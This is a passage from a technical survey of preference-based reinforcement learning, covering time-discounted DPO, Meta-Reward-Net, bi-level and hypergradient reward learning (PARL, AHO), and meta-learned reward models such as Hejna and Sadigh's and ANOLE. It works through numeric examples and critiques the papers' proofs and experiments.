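Practice can't prevent changes that happen over months, such as a shift in public opinion or in who is answering. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with these by giving each comparison a weight that shrinks with age. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They derive it from a weighted version of the usual reward-model loss, however, so the same weights can be used when updating a reward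 model:

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \ln P(A_i \succ B_i)$$

Here A is the preferred item in each pair, t is the round in which the person answered, T is the current round, and γ now discounts older comparisons instead of future rewards. The newest comparisons, from round T − 1, have a weight of 1.

Son and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in two of their three sets of language-model experiments. With this value, a comparison ten rounds older than the newest has a weight of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and one 50 rounds older has a weight of about 0.08. Over a long run with rounds of equal size, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the weight of the newest round. The effective memory is therefore about 20 rounds, although no comparison's weight ever reaches zero. With γ = 0.9, the effective memory would be about 10 rounds.

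In one of their tests, they spread 10,000 comparisons of responses over 100 rounds. To simulate a sudden change, they used one reward model to supply the preferences for the first 80 rounds and a different one for the last 20. Without discounting, the first 80 rounds have 80% of the total weight, so a model that fits the data will learn the old preferences wherever the two sets conflict. With γ = 0.95, those rounds have only about 35% of the weight, so it will learn the new ones.

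Son and colleagues varied the share of training preferences that differed between the two reward models from 50% to 100%. They measured how often the trained language model favoured the currently preferred response. When changes were large and late, discounting did better than ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points. When 70% or less of the preferences differed, the two methods performed about equally well. Discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same. When opinions shifted gradually from one country's to another's, putting each comparison's date in the prompt without discounting did not meaningfully improve results.

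They also compared discounting with a sliding window, which keeps recent comparisons at full weight and drops the rest, much like the Atari buffer. In a small synthetic test with 20 comparisons per round, both reached similar final accuracy, but discounting took fewer training steps. Discounting's final accuracy was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

All of these changes in preference were simulated, and the comparisons were collected in advance. In the third set of experiments, on helpfulness versus safety, Son and colleagues also set γ by a formula that used the round in which the preference changed. The formula gives 0.76 for a change at round 81 and 0.91 for one at round 51. A developer would rarely know when the change happened, so these results may be better than discounting would achieve in practice.

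### Telling a changed preference from a mistake

Suppose the reward model gives segment A a 90% chance of winning, and the person chooses B. The loss on this comparison is 2.3, whatever the reason for the choice. The person may have changed their mind or pressed the wrong key. Or their taste may be unchanged, and the reward model may be wrong about a kind of behaviour that the agent has only just started to show.

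The right update depends on why new answers differ from old ones. If the person has changed their mind, the old comparisons on that point are misleading and should lose weight. If the person made a slip, the new answer is misleading, and the model shouldn't fit it closely. If the agent's behaviour has changed, both old and new answers are correct. The model then needs more comparisons of the new behaviour, and discounting by age would throw away good data. Son and colleagues point out that ordinary DPO, which trains on all comparisons equally, in effect treats a change of mind as noise.

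Protection against mistakes can also slow the response to a real change in preference. Suppose the model's scores favour A by 5 points and the person picks B. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the gradient on the score difference has magnitude 0.99. Under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random, it is only 0.11, because such a surprising answer is probably a mistake. This is sensible for a single answer, but if the person really has changed their mind, the gradient from each new answer is still only about a ninth as large, so the scores move more slowly towards the new preference.

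One way to tell the cases apart is to ask some old questions again:

| What has changed | Answers to the old pairs | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The person's preference | Many reversed, with a pattern | Discount or drop the affected comparisons |
| Nothing; the person made a mistake | A few reversed, with no pattern | Fit less closely, or repeat doubtful questions |
| The agent's behaviour | Mostly the same as before | Keep old comparisons and ask about new behaviour |

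People sometimes answer a repeated question differently by mistake, even when their preference hasn't changed. If a person errs independently on 10% of answers, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time, or on average for between three and four of 20 repeated questions. If the person's preference has reversed on half of the questions, the answers to about ten will differ. Repeating 20 questions would use a fifth of the comparisons in the 100-comparison Walker experiment, but less than half a percent of the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game.

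## Can the reward model be updated by how well the agent's Q-function is learning?

The updates described so far train the reward model only to predict people's choices, and the agent then learns from whatever reward results. Two reward models may predict the stored comparisons equally well, and so have the same loss under the usual training objective, yet the Q-function may reach a sensible ranking of situations in far fewer steps with one than with the other.

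*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) builds on PEBBLE by adding a second loss, which adjusts the reward model so that the Q-function predicts the comparisons better after a step of training on the new reward. This is a form of bi-level optimisation, in which the inner level trains the Q-function and the policy on the current reward, and the outer level updates the reward model based on the results of that training.

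### A trial step for the Q-function

The outer level has to get a preference out of a Q-function. Liu and colleagues take the Q-value of the first state and action in each segment, and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula where the summed rewards would normally go:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{Q(A)}}{e^{Q(A)} + e^{Q(B)}}$$

The outer loss is the cross-entropy between these predictions and the recorded answers. It contains Q-values but no rewards, so the program can't differentiate it directly with respect to the reward model. The reward influences Q-values only through training, and Meta-Reward-Net therefore includes a small piece of training in the calculation:

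1. The program draws a batch of steps from the replay buffer, and the current reward model scores them.
2. It copies the Q-function and takes one gradient step on the copy, using those scores as rewards.
3. The copy predicts the stored comparisons, which gives the outer loss.
4. The program works out how the loss would change if the rewards in step 2 had been slightly different, and adjusts the reward model to lower it.
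5. It discards the copy, scores the same batch again with the adjusted reward model, and makes the real updates to the Q-function and the policy.

For one sampled step, the gradient in step 4 is

$$2\alpha \left( \nabla_{\hat\theta} L \cdot \nabla_{\theta} Q(s,a) \right) \nabla_{\psi}\, r(s,a)$$

where L is the outer loss, α is the Q-function's learning rate, θ and θ̂ are its parameters before and after the trial step, and ψ stands for the parameters of the reward model. The product in brackets measures how the outer loss would change if training raised the Q-value of the sampled step. If the loss would fall, the program raises the reward for that step. The step need not belong to any segment that people have compared, because a change to the network's parameters at one step also alters its output at similar ones.

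For example, suppose the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Segments A and B both start from entries of 1.0, and the person preferred A. The learning rate is 0.1, and the current training target for both entries is also 1.0, so the trial step does not change them.

The slope of the squared error is twice the error, so raising the reward by 1 would raise the entry after the trial step by 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. With equal Q-values, the predicted probability of A is 0.5, and the slope of the loss with respect to Q(A) is −0.5. The outer gradient is therefore −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1 on the reward for A's first step and +0.1 on the reward for B's.

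Gradient descent moves against the slope, so A's reward rises and B's falls. With an outer learning rate of 1, each reward changes by 0.1. The real update then moves the Q-values to 1.02 and 0.98, and the predicted probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

### What a single step leaves out

Liu and colleagues' objective assumes that the inner problem is solved, meaning that the Q-function minimises its own loss under the current reward. The trial step only approximates this solution, and the approximation error matters most for the later part of a segment.

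Suppose the policy would repeat the actions in segment A. With a discount of 0.99, raising the reward ten steps into the segment by 1 would eventually raise the first step's Q-value by 0.90. But if the Q-values are stored in a table, one trial update changes only the entry for the step that earned the reward and leaves the first step's Q-value unchanged. In a neural network, the update also changes the first step's Q-value, but the amount depends on how similarly the network represents the two steps, not on whether one leads to the other.

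Meta-Reward-Net keeps the ordinary loss on summed rewards as an auxiliary loss, which covers every step in both segments. Liu and colleagues argue that both losses are needed, because the ordinary one keeps the reward consistent with people's answers and the outer one makes it useful to the Q-function. A wrong answer would affect both losses.

Looking one step ahead also favours quick corrections. In the earlier example, the Q-value of standing still was 100 when its correct value had fallen to 20, and the agent passed up an alternative worth 40. If people prefer segments that start from the alternative, the outer loss keeps lowering the reward for standing still while the Q-values are in the wrong order, even if this takes the reward below its correct value of 0.2.

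This can speed up learning. With a reward of 0.2, the Q-value of standing fell below 40 after 138 replacements. With a reward of −1, the lowest that PEBBLE's reward model can give, it would take 36 replacements. But the reward is then wrong, and unless it rises again, the Q-value will keep falling toward −100. The ordinary loss may raise the reward again if the stored comparisons show that standing is better than, say, falling.

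Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use bi-level optimisation to deliberately tailor a reward to the learning algorithm. A designer supplies a reliable but sparse reward, such as a point for reaching the goal, together with hints that may be misleading. The inner level trains the agent on a learned blend of the two. The outer level evaluates the resulting policy by the reliable reward alone, and can reduce the weight of a bad hint to zero. Gupta and colleagues show that a flexible enough blend can also cancel certain biases in the learning algorithm.

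They can use an odd-looking reward because the reliable reward checks the outcome. Preference learning has no reliable reward to check against, only the comparisons. A reward that compensates for the flaws of one Q-function may also work poorly for a new agent, and in their main experiments Liu and colleagues don't train new agents on the finished reward models.

### Results with few comparisons

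Liu and colleagues tested Meta-Reward-Net on three walking and running tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with an error-free scripted teacher and ten runs per task. They compared it with PEBBLE, Preference PPO and SURF, which extends PEBBLE by using the reward model to label some unlabelled pairs. The table gives the number of comparisons and the interval between outer updates.

| Task | Comparisons | Outer-update interval (steps) |
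|---|---:|---:|
| Walker | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 5,000 |
| Quadruped | 700 | 3,000 |
| Button Press, Window Open | 100 | 5,000 |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Meta-Reward-Net outperformed the other preference-based methods with these budgets, by a large margin on the arm tasks. On those tasks, it still performed worse than SAC trained with the true reward. It also did better than PEBBLE in a later comparison by Bai and colleagues.

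Meta-Reward-Net's advantage depends on comparisons being scarce. Liu and colleagues tested budgets of 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons on Walker and Door Open, with five runs each. The gap between Meta-Reward-Net, PEBBLE and SURF narrowed as the budget grew. They suggest that with plentiful comparisons, the reward model already has the information that the outer loss would otherwise supply.

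The outer-update interval adds a fifth timing choice to the four in an ordinary schedule. Outer updates reuse stored comparisons, so they need no new answers and can happen between feedback sessions. Meta-Reward-Net uses B-Pref's implementation of PEBBLE. At B-Pref's session intervals, it would make 20 outer updates per session on Walker but only one every two sessions on Sweep Into.

The interval varies tenfold between tasks, and the table shows no obvious rule connecting it to the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues' main experiments use one value per task, so they don't show how much the choice matters. If the researchers chose these values by trying several and checking the true reward, part of the advantage may come from tuning that a developer without a true reward couldn't do.

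The outer loss is supposed to help by making the Q-function more accurate. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran each trained Q-function on the same ten trajectories and measured the mean squared difference from the true Q-values. The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Error on Walker | Error on Door Open |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAC with true reward | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |
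| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| SURF | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
| PEBBLE | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |

Meta-Reward-Net has a lower average error than PEBBLE on both tasks, but the spreads overlap. The differences are about 1.4 standard errors on Walker and 1.6 on Door Open, so neither is convincing alone. The units are also unclear. An agent that earns close to 1 per step on Walker has true Q-values near 100, so errors this small suggest that the researchers rescaled the values first.

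The better performance is thus more firmly established than the explanation for it. Meta-Reward-Net also updates its reward model more often than PEBBLE does, which might help regardless of what the Q-function contributes. The main comparisons don't control for this by giving PEBBLE the same number of extra updates on the ordinary loss.

### Does a Q-value measure what the person judged?

Liu and colleagues justify the outer loss by treating the Q-value of a segment's first step as the expected return of the segment. But a person judges the 50 or so recorded steps, while the Q-value is the expected return from taking the first recorded action and then following the current policy indefinitely. If the reward is constant and the discount is 0.99, about 60% of the Q-value comes from rewards more than 50 steps away.

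This causes trouble when the recorded behaviour differs from what the agent would do now. Suppose segment A shows the robot getting up from the floor, segment B shows it starting upright and falling over, and a person prefers A. The robot has since learned to walk from either position, but it starts walking sooner when already upright, so the correct Q-values for its current policy might be 60 for A's first step and 80 for B's.

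A perfectly accurate Q-function then gives A about a two-in-a-billion chance of being preferred, so the outer loss on this pair is 20. The loss is high even though the person's choice and the Q-function are both correct, because they are based on different things. To reduce the loss, the program raises the reward where A begins, with the robot on the floor, and lowers the reward where B begins, with the robot upright.

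The outer loss also provides no training signal when two segments begin with the same state and action and only then diverge. Their first Q-values are identical, so the predicted probability is 0.5 whatever happens next, and the two gradients cancel. Liu and colleagues list a related limitation, that their method can't separate the good actions within a trajectory from the bad ones.

The approximation should work better for recent segments, because the current policy would continue them in much the same way. Hu and colleagues' rule of asking only about the last few trajectories might therefore suit Meta-Reward-Net, though its outer loss also uses stored comparisons of older behaviour. Liu and colleagues chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, which doesn't favour recent behaviour.

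There is a way to get predictions about the recorded steps out of a Q-function. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from a Q-value leaves the immediate reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy. For the standing robot with a Q-value of 100, the implied reward is 100 − 99 = 1. The sum of these rewards over the segment doesn't depend on what the agent would do after the segment ends. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) describes a version for offline learning, in which the reward implied by the Q-function predicts the preference. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) goes further and uses no separate reward model.

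Meta-Reward-Net could in principle use the implied rewards in its outer loss. That loss would then be closer to an ordinary preference loss on the reward model, because a well-trained Q-function implies nearly the same rewards as the reward model it was trained on.

### What the convergence theorems establish

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a run of T updates, the smallest expected squared outer gradient is at most a constant times 1/√T. They also prove that the gradient of the Q-function's own loss tends to zero.

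The proofs assume that the outer loss is smooth, that the gradients of both losses are bounded, and that the reward model has bounded first and second derivatives. They also set the Q-function's learning rate proportional to 1/T and the reward model's proportional to 1/√T.

The first theorem is weaker than it may appear, because the outer gradient contains the Q-function's learning rate as a factor. In the scalar example, reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 would reduce the gradient's magnitude from 0.1 to 0.001, although the Q-function would still give the preferred segment only a 50% chance of being preferred. In the theorem, the learning rate falls as T grows, so the outer gradient shrinks even if the Q-function's predictions never improve, as long as the Q-function's derivatives stay bounded.

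A small outer gradient therefore doesn't show that the Q-function matches human preferences, and neither theorem establishes how good the policy will be. The evidence that Meta-Reward-Net works comes from its experiments.

### Accounting for the behaviour a reward produces

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applied bi-level optimisation to a different omission, the effect of a reward model update on which segments people will compare next. The segments come from a policy, and the policy is trained on the reward, so changing the reward model changes the segments too. Methods such as PEBBLE treat the compared segments as given in each update.

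PARL puts this dependence into the outer objective. It looks for the reward that best predicts people's choices between segments, where the segments come from the policy that is optimal for that reward. The gradient then has two parts. The first is the ordinary gradient, which improves predictions for the current segments. The second accounts for how changing the reward would change the policy and therefore the segments.

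The second part requires the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward. A gradient that includes such an effect is called a hypergradient. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, the robot's speed, and it earns ν per unit of speed but pays θ² in effort:

$$V(\nu, \theta) = \nu\theta - \theta^2$$

The slope with respect to θ is ν − 2θ, so the best speed is ν/2. An algorithm can find how the best speed changes with ν without solving the problem again, because the slope at the best speed must stay zero. Raising ν by a small amount raises the slope by the same amount, and each extra unit of speed lowers it by 2, so the best speed rises by half as much as ν.

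The 2 in this calculation is the curvature of the objective. With many policy parameters, it becomes the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters. The algorithm has to invert this table. The method also needs a single best policy. If going left and going right around an obstacle are equally good, a tiny change in the reward can switch the agent from one route to the other, so the derivative doesn't exist there. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore restrict their analysis to problems with a unique optimum.

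Under their assumptions, the error falls in proportion to 1/T over T episodes. They also report needing up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. The agents in such tasks use neural networks, for which a unique optimum is hard to guarantee.

### Hypergradients without the Hessian

The Hessian is impractical for networks of ordinary size. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) use a policy network with about 2.6 million parameters, so the Hessian would have about 7 trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 27 terabytes, and their graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory.

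*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh et al., 2025) avoids second derivatives by training two policies. One maximises the learned reward. The other maximises the learned reward minus a small multiple σ of the outer loss, so it gives up a little reward to produce behaviour on which the reward model predicts people's preferences better. The reward update combines the ordinary gradient of the outer loss with a term, scaled by 1/σ, that lowers the reward for the first policy's behaviour relative to the second's.

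A smaller σ makes the approximation more accurate, but dividing by it magnifies the sampling noise in the difference between the policies. According to Saxena and colleagues, the approximation contributes an error of order σ², and sampling with a batch of size B contributes an error of order 1/(σ²B). Reducing both errors to a target ε requires σ² to be about ε and B to be about 1/ε². With about 1/ε outer updates, the total is about 1/ε³ samples, which is the rate Gaur and colleagues prove, up to logarithmic factors.

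Saxena and colleagues improve this to 1/ε². A tenfold reduction in ε then costs about 100 times as many samples instead of 1,000. Their algorithm, Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO), uses a known fact about agents that earn a bonus for random behaviour, as SAC's do. The best policy for such an agent is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

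where τ, the temperature, sets the strength of the bonus. This formula shows directly how the policy responds to a change in Q-values. If two actions have equal Q-values and τ is 1, raising one of them by 0.1 raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.52. AHO learns how Q-values respond to the reward model's parameters in the same way as an agent learns a Q-function, with the gradient of the reward taking the place of the reward.

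Both proofs rely on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the slope of an objective to be steep wherever its value is far from the best. This rules out cases such as a robot stuck in an inefficient crawl that no small change can improve. Gaur and colleagues assume the condition holds for the combination of learned reward and outer loss, while Saxena and colleagues assume it only for the agent's objective.

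The newer proof also requires the policy network to come close to the Boltzmann policy and the Hessian at the chosen optimum to be invertible, even though the algorithm never computes a Hessian. Many networks violate the second condition. For example, many use ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the objective is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse.

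Saxena and colleagues tested AHO on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, with five runs of 500,000 steps. A scripted teacher provided 500 comparisons, in feedback sessions held every 20,000 steps. AHO earned more reward than Gaur and colleagues' algorithm on both tasks. The proof assumes that AHO samples new compared pairs at every outer update, but in the experiment it reused a small stored set, as PEBBLE does.

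The experiment doesn't show whether the hypergradient helps. Without it, AHO would be close to PEBBLE, with the same kind of sessions, ensemble and ordinary loss, but Saxena and colleagues compared AHO only with the other bi-level algorithm. They also set τ to 100 in the reward update, which divides the hypergradient's extra term by 100. Without an ablation, it is hard to know how much that term contributed.

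The objective that PARL and AHO share also raises a question. Suppose the agent either walks or falls in each segment, a teacher always prefers walking, and the reward model scores a walking segment g points higher than a falling one. The agent follows the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 3. The teacher's preference is easy to predict when a pair has one segment of each kind, but two segments of the same kind tie, and the loss is then at least 0.69.

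| Score gap g | Share of segments with walking | Pairs with one of each | Average loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 73% | 39% | 0.44 |
| 9 | 95% | 9% | 0.63 |

The smaller gap scores better on the objective, even though the agent falls more than five times as often under it, because failures make the comparisons easier to predict. PEBBLE's update can't favour bad behaviour in this way because it treats the segments as fixed. The example is artificial, and PARL lets a designer add other terms to the objective. But the example shows that including the policy's response doesn't necessarily help if the outer level measures only how predictable people's choices are.

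### A fast policy and a slow reward

Hypergradients describe how the best policy changes with the reward, but an agent in training doesn't have the best policy. Two-timescale learning keeps the agent's policy close to the best one by updating the policy and the reward at the same time, with much smaller steps for the reward. The reward then changes slowly enough that the policy can nearly finish adapting to it before it changes much.

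In a simple model, the policy moves a fraction α of the way towards its current optimum at each step, and the reward update shifts that optimum by β. The policy eventually trails the optimum by a constant distance of β/α, which is 0.1 when α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. Cutting β to 0.001 reduces the distance to 0.01.

For the distance to vanish, the ratio has to shrink during training. One suitable pair of step sizes at step t is

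$$\alpha_t = t^{-0.6}, \qquad \beta_t = t^{-0.9}$$

The ratio β/α falls from 0.13 at step 1,000 to 0.016 at step 1,000,000. Both α and β shrink slowly enough that learning never stalls, but fast enough for random errors to average out.

The usual guarantees need more than the right step sizes. The policy must converge to an optimum when the reward is held fixed, and that optimum must change smoothly with the reward. Sampling errors must have no consistent bias, and people's preferences must stay the same. Even then, the guarantee is typically only that the outer gradient approaches zero. Saxena and colleagues credit Hong and colleagues (2023) with early work on such methods for reinforcement learning, and list its guarantee as covering only finite sets of states and actions.

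Liu and colleagues' theorems use the opposite arrangement, in which the reward model's learning rate shrinks more slowly than the Q-function's. Their outer gradient passes through only one training step, so it doesn't depend on the Q-function having caught up with the reward model.

AHO's proof uses several policy updates before each reward update instead of shrinking the ratio. The policy's remaining error falls exponentially with the number of updates, so the proof needs relatively few of them, but that number can still be large in practice. In the earlier example of a standing robot with PEBBLE's settings, the error also shrinks exponentially, yet reducing it a hundredfold takes roughly 180,000 gradient steps, or nine of the 20,000-step intervals on Walker.

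The experiment separates the learning speeds of the reward model and the policy less strictly than the theory does. Saxena and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 for both. The reward model changes more slowly only because it takes at most 200 gradient steps per session, while the agent makes about 20,000 updates between sessions.

With a constant learning rate, the guarantee no longer holds, but the reward model stays responsive. Under the shrinking schedule above, a reward update at step 1,000,000 is about 500 times smaller than one at step 1,000. If the agent discovered an exploit that late, the reward would barely change even if people rated the exploit poorly.

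## Can a reward model be trained in advance to adapt from few comparisons?

PEBBLE's reward model starts from random weights, so it has to learn everything from the first comparisons, even facts that hold for most tasks, such as that a robot arm must reach an object before moving it. Meta-learning extracts such facts from earlier tasks that already have comparisons. An inner level adapts the reward model to each of these tasks, and an outer level adjusts the starting weights so that the model can adapt to a new task from only a few comparisons. Meta-Reward-Net also has an inner and an outer level, but both work on a single task.

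### Learning a starting point

The usual algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which dates from 2017. For each earlier task i, the program splits the comparisons into a support set S and a held-out set H. The inner level takes a gradient step on the support set:

$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta; S_i)$$

The outer level measures the loss of the adapted weights on the held-out set, and changes the starting weights to lower it:

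$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta_i; H_i)$$

Here θ stands for the starting weights, θᵢ for the weights after adapting to task i, and α and β for the step sizes. The second gradient passes through the inner step, so it shows how changing the starting weights would change the result of adapting.

Suppose a reward model has two weights, a and b, and scores a segment as abx, where x is how far the robot pushes a block to the right. People want the block on the right in half of the earlier tasks and on the left in the other half. The two segments in every comparison differ in x by 1.

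If b is 0, every segment scores zero and the loss is 0.69 on both kinds of task, whatever the value of a. Ordinary training on the pooled comparisons would stay there, because the two kinds of task cancel out. But a affects what happens next. With α = 0.5, a single comparison moves b to 0.25a or −0.25a, depending on the answer:

| Starting a | Score gap after one step | Probability given to the correct answer | Held-out loss |
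|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The outer level therefore raises a from 1 and leaves b at 0. The reward model still scores left and right equally, but one answer is now enough to make it score one of them much higher than the other.

A wrong answer has just as strong an effect. It lowers the probability of the correct choice to 0.10 when a = 3, compared with 0.44 when a = 1. If 10% of the support answers are wrong during meta-training, the best value of a is about 3. If none are wrong, the outer level keeps raising a, so the model relies more and more on each answer. Meta-training on error-free scripted answers may therefore prepare a reward model poorly for learning from people's answers.

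### Adapting the reward model to a new robot task

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pre-trained reward models with MAML and then used them in agents similar to PEBBLE's. They pre-trained the models on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark, with 25 arrangements of the objects in each task. For each arrangement, a script used the true reward to label 6,000 comparisons between segments of behaviour. The segments came from controllers that could already do the task, controllers built for other arrangements or tasks, and random actions.

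On a new task, training went as follows:

1. Every 5,000 steps, the program asks for 8 to 20 comparisons.
2. It resets the reward model to the pre-trained weights.
3. It takes up to 40 gradient steps on all the comparisons collected for the new task, stopping once the model reproduces 95% of the answers. If 40 steps aren't enough, it continues with an ordinary optimiser.
4. The agent goes back to learning with SAC. Whenever the program draws a batch from the replay buffer, it computes the rewards with the newest model.

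The reset in step 2 matters because MAML optimises the pre-trained weights to work well after a few update steps, not after 20 sessions of further training. The reset also prevents the earliest comparisons from getting more training than the latest. To test the reset, Hejna and Sadigh ran a version that started from the pre-trained weights but then updated them in PEBBLE's usual way, without resets. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. This is some evidence for resetting, though the version without resets also used a different optimiser.

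The pre-trained method was tested on six new tasks, with 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Over five runs per task, its agents reached nearly 100% success on almost all six. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from budgets this small. With 20 times as many comparisons, the largest budget used for it, PEBBLE roughly matched the pre-trained method. Halving the pre-trained method's budget made little difference on three of the tasks.

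These savings exclude the 1.5 million comparisons used for pre-training, which would take people about 1,700 hours at four seconds each. Pre-training therefore makes sense mainly when the earlier tasks already have reward functions or trained controllers that can supply the answers.

The comparison budgets were small enough for Hejna and Sadigh to replace the script with a person. One expert gave 64 comparisons for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, with two runs of each method. PEBBLE never solved the window task. The expert skipped fewer pairs from the pre-trained agents than from PEBBLE and judged them more accurately, probably because the pre-trained agents were already handling objects, so their segments looked different from one another. PEBBLE often showed two nearly identical arm movements. For these two tasks, Hejna and Sadigh also lengthened the interval between rounds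 of comparisons to 10,000 steps, hoping to see more of what each policy had learned before asking again.

In a simpler task, moving a jointed arm to a target, four people gave 48 comparisons per policy. The pre-trained method did better with all four. It continued to perform well as long as a person's answers agreed with the true reward at least 75% of the time. Error-free training could make a model rely too heavily on people's answers, so this result is reassuring, but each person trained only one policy with each method.

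The last test used a real robot arm. Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation with scripted comparisons, then measured how far from the goal the real arm or block ended up:

| Task | Pre-trained (cm) | PEBBLE (cm) | Distance that counts as success (cm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Push a block, first goal | 18.8 | 28.0 | 5 |
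| Push a block, second goal | 5.6 | 17.3 | 5 |

The pre-trained method came closer every time, but its average distance never met the paper's standard for success. Some of the remaining error may come from moving out of simulation rather than from the reward.

### When the new task is unlike the old ones

Hejna and Sadigh expect that a reward model trained from scratch would do better than an adapted one if the new task were very different from the earlier ones. They did not test this, since their new tasks involved doors, drawers, windows and buttons, much like the earlier ones.

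In an even easier test, a simulated robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. It learned this from about 100 comparisons, whether they arrived 3, 5 or 10 at a time, while PEBBLE fell well short with 1,000. But 1.5 is exactly the average of the ten training speeds, so a reward model that only averaged its earlier tasks would already favour speeds between 1.25 and 1.75.

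The door-closing task shows how earlier tasks can mislead a reward model. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way. The pre-trained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, as many of the earlier tasks required. Hejna and Sadigh describe this as a case where pre-training restricted the reward model too much.

A designer with no suitable earlier tasks can bring in prior knowledge in other ways. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) combines a reward learned from comparisons with a rough one supplied in advance, such as the negative distance between the gripper and the object. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines human answers with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. On five Meta-World tasks, this method matched or beat PEBBLE with half as many human comparisons. That reduction is much smaller than Hejna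 and Sadigh's, but the method needs no library of earlier robot tasks.

*PrefO2O* goes furthest, using no human comparisons on the new task. It trains a reward model on preferences from earlier tasks, together with a network that summarises how preferred and rejected behaviour differed. It then freezes the second network and uses it to generate answers for the new task. This can work only if the new task's preferences follow the old patterns. In the block example, people wanted left and right equally often, so pre-training could not reveal which side the next person wants.

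### Identifying a task from ten comparisons

If the new goal belongs to a family of goals that the agent has already practised, the comparisons only have to identify which goal it is. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, used this idea to build ANOLE, a method that trains one policy on many tasks and gives it a short list of numbers, z, representing the current task. A second network takes z and two pieces of behaviour and predicts which piece a person with that goal would prefer.

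For a new task, the program samples a pool of candidate values of z and requests ten comparisons. It chooses the candidate whose predictions disagree with the fewest answers and gives it to the policy, which pursues the new goal without further training. No reward model changes while the agent is learning, so the reward stays stationary.

Choosing the questions resembles a game of twenty questions in which some answers may be lies. The program fixes the number of questions K and the number of wrong answers E that it should tolerate. After k answers, a candidate that has disagreed with e of them has the weight

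$$V(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e} \binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

A candidate's weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could be wrong without exceeding the error limit. With ten questions and two permitted errors, every candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After the first answer, candidates consistent with it have a weight of 46 and the others have 10, so one contrary answer greatly reduces a candidate's weight but doesn't eliminate it. The program looks for the pair of trajectories that would split the total weight most evenly between the two possible answers.

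Tolerating errors reduces the number of goals that a fixed number of questions can tell apart. Ten answers can form 1,024 different sequences, so if every answer is correct, they can distinguish up to 1,024 goals. If each candidate goal needs 56 of those sequences to allow for up to two wrong answers, ten questions can reliably distinguish at most 18.

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated tasks in which the goal was a direction, speed or location. Each scripted answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. At that rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong in 32% of trials, which is more errors than the weights allow for. ANOLE still did much better than a version that eliminated a candidate after a single disagreement, a rule that would keep the correct goal through all ten answers only 11% of the time. The two versions performed equally well when every answer was correct.

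In a trial with human judges, 6.2% of the answers were wrong, and ANOLE did better than it had with the scripted errors. The judges were told which direction to favour and compared simple drawings of the robot's path, so the trial measured how accurately they could apply a given goal. In two of the three tasks, the only unknown was whether the robot should run forwards or backwards, and one correct answer would be enough to determine that.

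ANOLE uses ten comparisons where Hejna and Sadigh's method uses hundreds or thousands, but the two methods solve different problems. ANOLE can only choose among goals that its policy has learned to pursue, and it assumes that only the reward differs between tasks. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model can keep learning as comparisons come in, so a person might be able to teach it a goal that was missing from the pre-training.

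### Spreading the scores of new responses

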